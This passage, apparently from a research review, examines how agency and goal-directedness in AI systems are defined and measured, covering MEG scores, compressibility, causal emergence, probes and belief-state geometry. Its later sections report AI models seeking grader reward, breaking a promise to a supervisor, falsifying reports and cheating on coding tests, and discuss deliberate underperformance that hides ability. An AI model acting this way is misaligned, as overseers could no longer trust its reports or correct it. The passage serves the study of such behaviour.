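| Goals or norms | A principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones | Nearly all systems with inputs and outputs |
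| Adaptivity | The changes in behaviour that count as adapting | Many systems with inputs and outputs |

To argue that individuality depends on a frame, "Agency Is Frame-Dependent" relies on Jiang's finding that optimal policies and Bellman errors change with the boundary between agent and environment. It cites the wrong result from Jiang's paper, a proposition about whether a common theoretical assumption can be checked from data, but Jiang lists the boundary-dependent quantities elsewhere in that paper.

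A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball illustrates the second condition. The energy came from the ball and its operator, so the wall doesn't seem to be the source of its action, whereas a bird flapping its wings does. Abel and colleagues argue that a causal model can settle such cases only after someone has chosen the model's variables.

The third premise is based on the fact that many rewards fit any given behaviour, so some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, must rule out the idea that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. In support of the fourth premise, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

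Once someone has chosen a boundary, a system is an agent if it meets the other three conditions. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency must depend on the frame because those three conditions do. They say the argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone, since one could reply that a different boundary picks out a different system. They call the argument purely philosophical, and they don't define a frame mathematically or offer a proof. They also say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible.

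The last step needs more support, because a conjunction can be independent of the frame even if each of its parts depends on it. Whether a bench is to the left or right of a tree depends on where you stand. But the claim that it is both to the left and to the right is false wherever you stand.

The rock and the counter are a similar case. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by the same authors, proves that a system has zero plasticity in every environment if its output is constant or depends only on its own past outputs. Abel and colleagues describe adaptivity as the influence of inputs on outputs, so neither the rock nor the counter is adaptive, whatever goal an observer assigns to it. This means that, for a fixed interface, neither is an agent in any frame that keeps this meaning of adaptivity. The argument for frame-dependence is stronger against claims that a system is an agent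 than against claims that it isn't.

### From a necessary choice to an arbitrary one

Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that someone could have chosen differently, or that there is no reason to prefer one option to another. The four premises support only the first meaning, and Abel and colleagues don't give a separate argument for the second. They even suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for selecting frames, which would be a reason to prefer one frame to another.

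There is also reason to reject any frame that classifies every possible system the same way, because it can't tell systems apart. Suppose a system counts as adaptive only if there is a change in the complete rule that maps everything it has observed to what it does next. No system can meet this condition, because any change that experience causes is already part of the rule. Even a person who spends ten years learning chess would not count as adaptive. Rejecting such frames narrows the choice but still leaves more than one.

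Other disagreements disappear when people state their choices. Every observer can agree that the thermostat's output changes with the temperature and that its switching rule does not. Two people who use "adapts" for different kinds of change can therefore agree about everything the thermostat does. Abel and colleagues could reply that the question "Is the thermostat an agent?" still has no answer without a frame, and this seems right. But an answer would not help an assessor who already knows both facts to predict the thermostat's behaviour.

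### Velocity, conversion rules and invariants

Physicists also use quantities that depend on a frame. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other. Some quantities, such as the difference between two passengers' velocities, are the same in both frames. Abel and colleagues provide no comparable rule for converting agency between frames, and they identify no measure of agency that stays the same across them.

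Their paper on plasticity comes closer. It measures influence by directed information, which counts only the information that earlier events carry about later ones. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button at random. A light then comes on, with probability 0.8 on the same side as the button and otherwise on the other side. The agent then presses the button on the lit side, and the game ends.

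The first press provides 0.278 bits of information about the light, which is the agent's empowerment in this game. For someone who knows the first press, the light provides 0.722 bits about the second press, which is the agent's plasticity. The two add up to 1 bit, the total information that the presses and the light share. If we call the light the agent and the button-presser its environment, the two figures swap and the total stays the same. The paper proves that directed information always obeys this conservation law.

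This gives a conversion rule and an invariant, but only for swapping the names "agent" and "environment". Converting measurements is harder when the boundary between the two moves. For example, counting the sampler's random number as an observation raised the information between the mouse's observations and actions from 0.278 bits to 1 bit, and nobody could calculate the second figure from the first without knowing how the sampler works.

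The measures also depend on which part of the interaction the assessor considers. If the assessor considers only the first button press, the agent's plasticity is zero, because the light comes on afterwards. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on the same definitions and keeps their dependence on chosen periods of observation and action. Plasticity also depends on the environment, and is always zero in a deterministic one. If a simulator always starts from the same random seed, every system in it, including a person, has zero plasticity. Using a new seed each time can make the same system's plasticity positive.

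Samengo's gas also has a conserved total, because the demon's memory gains the entropy that the molecules lose. But the apparent goal disappears from any description that includes both the memory and the molecules. The invariants of mechanics still describe motion, whereas this total describes a system in which nothing is goal-directed. MEG's score is also invariant when the utility function is rescaled, but rescaling is more like converting metres to feet than changing observers.

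In a footnote, Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system, and so not objective. The example of velocity partly answers this objection, because a passenger's speed relative to the platform is a matter of fact even though it is a relation. The objection is stronger where there is no rule for converting between frames, because assessors then can't translate each other's verdicts into their own frames.

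Ohmura and colleagues repeat Barandiaran and colleagues' objection that boundaries defined by observers lead to an infinite regress. The regress follows only if boundaries don't exist until someone defines them. A person can measure a train's speed from the platform without anyone first choosing a frame for measuring that person.

### Testing the case against objective goals

Rajcic and Søgaard use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with a series of cases that are awkward for such measures. Several of the cases challenge MEG, so we can check them by calculating the MEG score.

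The first case removes the cheese from the mouse's grid, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that any agent would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG is 0 here, as it is for any goal a system can't affect. They accept this in a footnote, but object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get. This is true, but a score of 0 means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. MEG's weakness here is that a mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there also scores 0. An assessor could correct this by putting cheese in the grid.

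A second case replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse reaches whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that the result depends on how the modeller represents the situation. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem covers goals that the system's actions cannot affect, but here the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility. The theorem's proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is 0 under either representation.

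Granularity is a more serious problem. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might want it now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. If all the cheese in a test is cheddar, and the mouse moves towards it with probability 0.8, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" get the same score, 0.19 nats.

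Using brie in half the trials can separate "wants cheese" from "wants only cheddar". If the mouse moves towards brie just as often, "wants cheese" still scores 0.19. "Wants only cheddar" predicts nothing in the brie trials, so its score falls to 0.10. An assessor can test further distinctions in the same way, but some will always remain untested. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on how finely the assessor divides the outcomes. Still, untested distinctions are a problem for all conclusions from limited evidence. A thermostat's record can't exclude a switching rule that changes in 2050, but few people would infer that the rule depends on the observer.

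Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse smells the cheese and observes the other's decision, but the two decide simultaneously. In the paper's causal graph, each decision affects the other, and this loop prevents the usual calculation. These assumptions conflict, because mice that decide simultaneously can't see each other's decisions in time to use them, so there is no arrow between the decisions. If one mouse decides first, there is an arrow only from its decision to the other's. If they keep reacting to each other, each reaction comes after the move that caused it, and a graph with a separate node for each moment has no loop.

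The mice's policies can still form a loop, because the best policy for each may depend on the other's. Kenton and colleagues permit such loops among mechanisms but not among object-level variables. An assessor can also calculate one mouse's MEG by treating the other's policy as part of the environment. Suppose there is cheese on both sides, but a mouse can eat only if it is alone on its side. If the other mouse goes left with probability 0.7, going right succeeds with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that goes right 80% of the time then has an MEG of 0.19 for the goal of eating. If the other mouse starts choosing each side equally often, both moves succeed half the time, and the first mouse's MEG falls to 0 even though its behaviour is the same.

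The score therefore depends on which other agents a system interacts with, which matters for AI systems that interact with people and with each other. Rajcic and Søgaard are also right that finding policies that are each the best response to the other can take an impractical amount of computation. For example, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to work out which. But a calculation can have the same answer for everyone even if it is too long for anyone to finish.

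### Goals and internal states

Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking inside the system as a way to avoid these problems, because different internal states can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. An experimenter could offer the mouse yellow plastic to find out what it will pursue, but would then be relying on its behaviour, not on its internal states alone.

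Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks on one of two classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers, called probes, to identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough data to judge, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights 2 and 3, or −2 and −3, it multiplies the input by 6. With weights 2 and −3, or −2 and 3, it multiplies the input by −6. Each weight has the same average in both groups, and no linear probe on the weights can separate the groups, but the product of the weights always does. A probe can therefore fail because it uses the wrong feature. The experiment also used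 training tasks as a stand-in for goals, but a network that only sorts data points isn't steering anything towards an outcome.

### Compressibility as a fact about data

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reply to both papers. It holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 KB uncompressed. They compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, so the last contains no pattern that the compression method can use.

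The same test works on the mouse. If we already know where the cheese was in 1,000 trials, a plain list of the mouse's moves takes 1,000 bits. Using the fact that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time shortens the list to about 722 bits. If stating that fact takes 100 bits, the net saving is 178 bits. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity similarly measures how short a description of one set of data can be when another set is already known. The philosophers Suñé and Martínez use it to derive a criterion for real patterns.

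Someone could object that the 100 bits depend on the language of the description. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the data x in two general-purpose programming languages, then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on the data. To prove it, write an interpreter for one language in the other. Adding the interpreter to any program translates it, and the interpreter's length doesn't grow with the data.

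Suppose stating the mouse's habit takes 100 bits in one language and 150 in another. Since the habit saves 0.278 bits per trial, it is worth stating after about 360 trials in the first language and 540 in the second. Two observers using these languages may disagree after 400 trials about whether there is a pattern, but they will agree after further trials. This is the strongest reply to the claim that such patterns are only a matter of perspective.

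But more data can't help us choose between descriptions that make the same predictions. "It wants cheese and succeeds 80% of the time" saves as many bits in encoding the data as "its output matches its input 80% of the time". The first description might itself be 20 bits shorter in one language and 20 bits longer in another, and more trials wouldn't change either difference. Both descriptions also fit the noisy wire, so compressibility shows that a system's behavior is regular, but not that the system has a goal.

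*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) adds that data-scientific practice complicates Dennett's view that simple high-level models are compressed descriptions. The mouse example is one reason for caution, because the hypothesis about cheese is short but recovering the mouse's actual moves takes another 722 bits.

Modeling a statistical process instead of a single record can remove even the dependence on language. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, noted that researchers could already construct a minimal model with the greatest possible predictive power, but had not proved it unique. Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved uniqueness for causal states, but the resulting model is the same for the mouse as for the wire.

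### Whether a rock can run any program

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose a rock passes through six different physical states. We can call the first and fourth "first left", the second and fifth "second left", and the third and sixth "right". Under these labels, the rock has run the counter's program twice. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern of its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

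An observer uses the same method to assign the rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer sees what happens and then chooses an interpretation that fits.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such labels cover only what actually happened. A system implements a program only if it would also make the right transition from every other state and for every other input. If someone had heated Putnam's rock halfway through, it would have entered a physical state with no label, and nothing guarantees that it would have continued the cycle.

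Chalmers admits that this isn't enough for automata without inputs. A rock meets the stricter condition for every such automaton if it contains a reliable clock and a part that can hold many different settings, like a dial. Chalmers therefore also requires the program's states to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. This could distinguish the frozen network from the look-up table, because the table has no separate parts that correspond to the network's units. However, someone still has to decide what counts as a separate part.

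Chalmers's reply is less useful for identifying goals. A policy already includes the system's responses to histories that never occur, and McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment. An assessor could therefore know which program a thermostat runs, and what it would do at every temperature, and still find several goals that fit its behavior.

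## What the tests find in trained networks

Several goals can be consistent with everything a system would do, so experiments on trained networks usually address narrower questions, such as whether a network stores a map of its surroundings or whose preferences it follows. The answers can still depend on how the researchers describe the network and how much data they collect. An assessor can check how much each of these matters by changing one at a time and repeating the measurement.

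### Six checks on a measurement

| Check | What the assessor does | Why the result might change |
|---|---|---|
| Recoded observations | Gives the observations new labels, one for one | Some measures depend on how the labels are numbered |
| Moved boundary | Counts the sampler, notes or early layers as inside the system, then as outside | The mouse's observations and actions share 0.278 bits with the sampler inside and 1 bit with it outside |
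| Different time step | Records only every second or third step | Every third output of the counter is the same, so its complexity falls from 1.58 bits to 0 |
| Shifted state distribution | Changes how often each situation occurs | The mouse's 0.278 bits fall to 0.105 if the cheese is on the left 90% of the time |
| Untrained network | Measures the same architecture with random weights | The architecture alone may produce the score |
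| Look-up-table copy | Replaces the network with its stored responses | The score may depend on how the network computes its responses |

Recoding matters because many practical measures rely on correlation. Suppose a network unit copies the mouse's position, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The unit's correlation with the position is 1. If someone renumbers the positions 1, 3, 0 and 2, respectively, without changing the unit, the correlation falls to 0. The mutual information stays at 2 bits because the unit still determines the position exactly.

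A good measure should give the same score after recoding. If it is meant to detect something that training produced, it should score an untrained network differently from a trained one. Scores may reasonably change with the choice of boundary, time step or distribution, but if a different choice reverses the ranking of two systems, the original ranking holds only for the original choice.

### Causal emergence during training

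Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, tracked causal emergence in agents as they learned six tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used the version of causal emergence in which a whole predicts the future better than its parts do. For each task, they ran every combination of two learning algorithms and two architectures, one of which had memory, with 10 random seeds per combination. They froze each network at 21 points in its training and recorded 10 test episodes each time, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

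One test of whether causal emergence changes in line with reward uses statistics that describe the course of causal emergence, such as its trend and number of peaks. These statistics are reduced to two dimensions, and a linear model is fitted to predict reward from the result. The global alignment score compares the direction in which predicted reward rises with the direction from start to end. It is 1 if the two directions match and −1 if they are opposite.

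| Task | Global reward alignment |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

Local scores, which average the alignment of single steps, were all between 0 and 0.03. Global scores were significantly higher than those from random projections but not significantly different from those of standard measures such as the entropy or magnitude of the network's activity.

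The formula may explain this. If the model predicts reward as w·e + b, where e is a point in the two-dimensional space, the predicted change in reward from start to end is w·(e_end − e_start). The alignment score always has the same sign as this change, so any measure from which the model correctly predicts a rise in reward gets a positive score. Pigozzi and Levin removed straight-line trends over time before fitting the model, which weakens the connection, but they report comparable results without that step.

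They also used data from the first 20% of training to predict each agent's final reward. Causal emergence predicted it better than the best single standard measure in all six tasks. Compared with all the standard measures combined, causal emergence did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combined measures improved the predictions in three tasks and made no difference in the other three, so it seems to provide some information that the standard measures lack.

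Pigozzi and Levin studied only agents, so their results don't test whether causal emergence detects agency. A network that classifies images might show the same pattern as it learns. Another limitation is that final reward measures success at the designers' goal, so an agent that reliably pursued a different goal would count as a failure. Pigozzi and Levin also caution that their results don't show that causal emergence drives learning.

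### Estimation in high dimensions

Pigozzi and Levin measured 64 units in each network. If each unit could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible states, and no experiment could observe more than a tiny fraction of them.

Small samples make unrelated variables look related. For two independent variables with a and b equally likely values, the mutual information calculated directly from N observations is too high by about (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits on average. With 10 values each and 300 observations, that is 0.19 bits when the true value is 0. If no value of either variable repeats in the 300 observations, the estimate is log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits, regardless of how the variables are related. An assessor can estimate this error by shuffling the data so that each present state is paired with a future state from some other time, then repeating the calculation.

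Researchers can avoid counting states by assuming that the variables follow a joint normal distribution. The mutual information between two variables then depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

If two units are jointly normal, the mutual information between them can be calculated from their correlation alone. A correlation of 0.8, for example, gives 0.74 bits. Pigozzi and Levin assumed joint normality after adjusting each unit's values to fit a normal distribution more closely, but 28.53% of the units still failed a test of normality. Units that pass the test might still not be jointly normal. Suppose three units are each positive and negative equally often, and the third is positive exactly when the signs of the other two match. The third unit is uncorrelated with either of the others, so the formula gives 0 for both pairs. A calculation that used both units together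 but only their correlations would also give 0, although together they determine the third unit's sign, which is 1 bit of the kind of synergy that causal emergence is supposed to measure.

They also reduced the number of dimensions by splitting the 64 units into two groups and averaging each group. If one unit rises while another in its group falls by the same amount, the average doesn't change. A simple recoding check would be to reverse the sign of one unit's recorded values, which loses no information but changes the group's average and could therefore change the score.

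### A proposed signature of agency

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, used a measure that needs no access to the network. With S as the observation, A as the action and S′ as the next observation, they define

P = I(S,A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

The information in the numerator of P can't exceed either H(S) + H(A) or H(S′), so P is at most ½. If actions depend on observations, S and A share information, and P must be below ½. Hafez and colleagues call this reduction the "informational cost of agency". They measured 21 trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and found an average P of 0.33. They contrast this with a double pendulum, which has no observation-dependent actions and had a P of about 0.48 in a companion study.

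A comparison with a non-agent is useful, but a P of one third doesn't identify an agent. In each of these cases, S is a fair coin toss.

| Action A | Next observation S′ | Does A depend on S? | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S | Copies A | Yes | 1/3 |
| Independent coin toss | S XOR A | No | 1/3 |
| Independent coin toss | Records both S and A | No | 1/2 |
| Independent coin toss | New coin toss | No | 0 |

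The second system ignores its observations completely, yet it has the same score as the first.

Small samples can also produce a P of one third. Each HalfCheetah observation has 17 numbers and each action has 6, so S, A and S′ contain 40 numbers. Hafez and colleagues sorted each number into one of three bins, which allows 3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, but calculated P from windows of only 300 steps. They grouped the variables by body part to make the calculation manageable. But if every observation and every action were still unique within a window, the three entropies and the mutual information would all be 8.23 bits, and P would be exactly 1/3 even for random actions.

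With extremely sparse data, H(S′) and H(S,A) would be equal, but in the experiment they differed by 0.56 bits on average. A shuffled control would show how much of the result comes from the sample size. Hafez and colleagues report that four bins gave unreliable estimates and that bins with equal numbers of values gave flat, uninformative ones. They argue that similar values of P in conversations with language models make an estimation error less likely, but the same error could affect those values too.

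Hafez and colleagues also used P and three related entropy measures to detect disturbances such as sensor noise and stronger gravity. Together, the four measures detected 89.3% of 168 disturbances, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that tracked the reward. A disturbance counted as detected if any measure was more than three standard deviations from its normal level in any of the about 710 windows after the disturbance began. If the values were independent and normally distributed, a single measure would cross that threshold at least once in 85% of undisturbed runs. The windows overlap, so the real rate is probably lower, but Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no separate test for false alarms.

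### Beliefs inside transformers

Researchers can look inside a network instead of calculating a score. They search for the causal states that an optimal predictor must track. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports such a search in a transformer trained to predict the outputs of Mess3, a random process with three hidden states.

An observer of such a process can assign a probability to each of the three hidden states. These probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle. In a simpler process, the hidden state might be A, B or C and never change. Each output names the state correctly with probability 0.8 and names each of the other two with probability 0.1. If the observer starts with equal probabilities, an output of A moves the belief to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A second A then moves it to (0.97, 0.015, 0.015), whereas a B would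 move it to (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). For Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

The researchers recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They found a linear projection of these recordings onto a plane where the points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The resemblance was closer when prediction error was lower.

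Testing the projection on new histories is important because a linear map can find beliefs even in a look-up table. If the table's memory holds one number for each row, with 1 for the current row and 0 for the others, a linear map can assign any belief to each row. It will fit perfectly on the rows used to construct it, but it can't predict the beliefs for other rows.

The experiment shows that the transformer represented what an ideal predictor would believe, but not that it had a goal, since it was only predicting. Baltieri and colleagues, who cite five studies of this kind, point out that a compact representation learned from a policy's own experience may describe only what happens under that policy. An experimenter could test this in the reset-and-hold controller's environment by holding the hidden bit for longer than the controller ever does. A network with a full model of the environment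 would keep updating its beliefs, while one that had learned only the usual interaction might not.

### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for beliefs in a network that also acts. Besides running the test with the useless key, they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B cross grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. They gave it each full grid as text. All of its moves were optimal in open grids, compared with 66.6% in the most maze-like grids.

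Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance, which is evidence against a simple habit such as preferring to go right. Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

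Researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each grid square from the network's activity. A non-linear probe correctly identified 75.7% of squares in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. Its predicted positions for the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned in writing about its next move, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

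The researchers then compared the model's moves with these decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers attribute many of the model's failures to an inaccurate map rather than a weak goal. This interpretation is reasonable, but some agreement would occur by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards any goal in a different row and column from the model, so an incorrect map can easily make a wrong move look right. The decoded map also includes the probe's own mistakes. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

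In a preliminary test of whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect, so the model may not have been using the map there.

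### Probes for goals and tests of effort

According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera looked for goal-directedness by training probes to distinguish the activations of networks trained with sparse and dense loss functions. They took sparsity to correspond to goal-directedness. But a probe learns whatever separates the two groups, which may have nothing to do with goals. If sparse training produced smaller activations, a probe could separate the groups by size alone, and would then classify a network as goal-directed after someone scaled its activations down. Networks trained with sparse but random feedback would be a useful control.

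Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team estimated a system's abilities in controlled settings, calculated the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compared it with what the system did. Arghal and colleagues report the finding that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct from performance and generalises across tasks.

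Suppose a model completes each of two steps correctly 80% of the time in separate tests. If its errors are independent, it could complete a task that needs both steps 64% of the time. If it completes the task only 32% of the time, it is achieving half of what it could. This calculation assumes that the model tried its best in the separate tests. If it had deliberately scored only about 57% on each step, its apparent limit would be 32% and it would seem to be making full use of its abilities. The assessor also has to choose the task, so the method measures commitment to a known goal and can't discover an unknown one.

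### Whose wishes a model follows

A trained model may have learned to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

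They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and transcripts. One set described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other set swapped the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so imitation would not explain a change in style. If R is the rate at which a copy uses a given style, the measure is

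gap = ln[ R₁/(1 − R₁) ] − ln[ R₂/(1 − R₂) ]

where the grader prefers the style in copy 1 and the other party prefers it in copy 2. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier version of the experiment failed because it changed beliefs about only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, would read that European law required a certain style and infer that the leadership wanted it too. Making the parties' demands conflict rules out that inference.

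The researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, then checked the method on them. The gaps mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader over users in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. The result still suggests that a change in the gap is easier to interpret than its absolute size.

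They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gaps in favour of the grader grew as training continued, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply respond more strongly to any document about preferences.

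Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the gap calculated from these rates.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
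| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary test in that condition would have made it look reliable. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

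The method also distinguished ordinary models from models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had led them to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these models' choices, but it applies only to the parties and tasks tested. Something the researchers didn't include might influence the models' choices more. If a model shows no gap, its choices may not depend on the grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affects its actions. The method also doesn't determine whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

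### The state of mechanistic methods

Models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and researchers have begun to look for those beliefs directly. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is better evidence that the model uses the representation than a probe alone would be.

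A complete account of a network's mechanisms would show whether it computes its answers or stores them, but leading teams have moved away from that aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an assessor who reads only the text may miss more. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

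Newer tools that read concepts from a network's intermediate layers still depend on choices about data. One such tool, the J-lens, averages measurements from many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups the network's activity into clusters, fits each cluster separately and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their evaluations, this version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. An assessor would still need to check whether it works as well on text unlike the examples used to fit it.

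### Which checks the experiments included

The table covers the main experiments in the four studies with the most detailed designs.

| Check | Causal emergence in training | P in HalfCheetah | Language model in grids | Beliefs about graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoded observations | No | Other bins, with poor results | Rotated and reflected grids, same symbols | No, but swapped preferences |
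| Moved boundary | No | No | Probes at three layers | No |
| Different time step | No | No | No | No |
| Shifted state distribution | Six tasks, but new agents for each | Noise, gravity and outside forces | Grid size, walls and keys | 14 coding evaluations |
| Untrained network | No separate comparison | No, but a pendulum | No | No, but early and late checkpoints |
| Look-up-table copy | No | No | No | No |

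Changing the time step would often take little work. Pigozzi and Levin could recalculate causal emergence from every other recorded step without training new agents. For a language model, the assessor would first have to decide whether a step is a word fragment, a move in the grid or a whole conversation.

A large network can't be copied into a complete look-up table, but we can still work out how such a copy would affect each measure. P would stay the same because it uses only observations and actions. Pigozzi and Levin's score would be undefined because a table has no layer of 64 units, so the score can't be a property of the policy alone. A table also can't learn from documents about graders. Separate tables made from the two fine-tuned copies would together reproduce the gap exactly, but neither table alone would show how the original model responds to a change in its beliefs.
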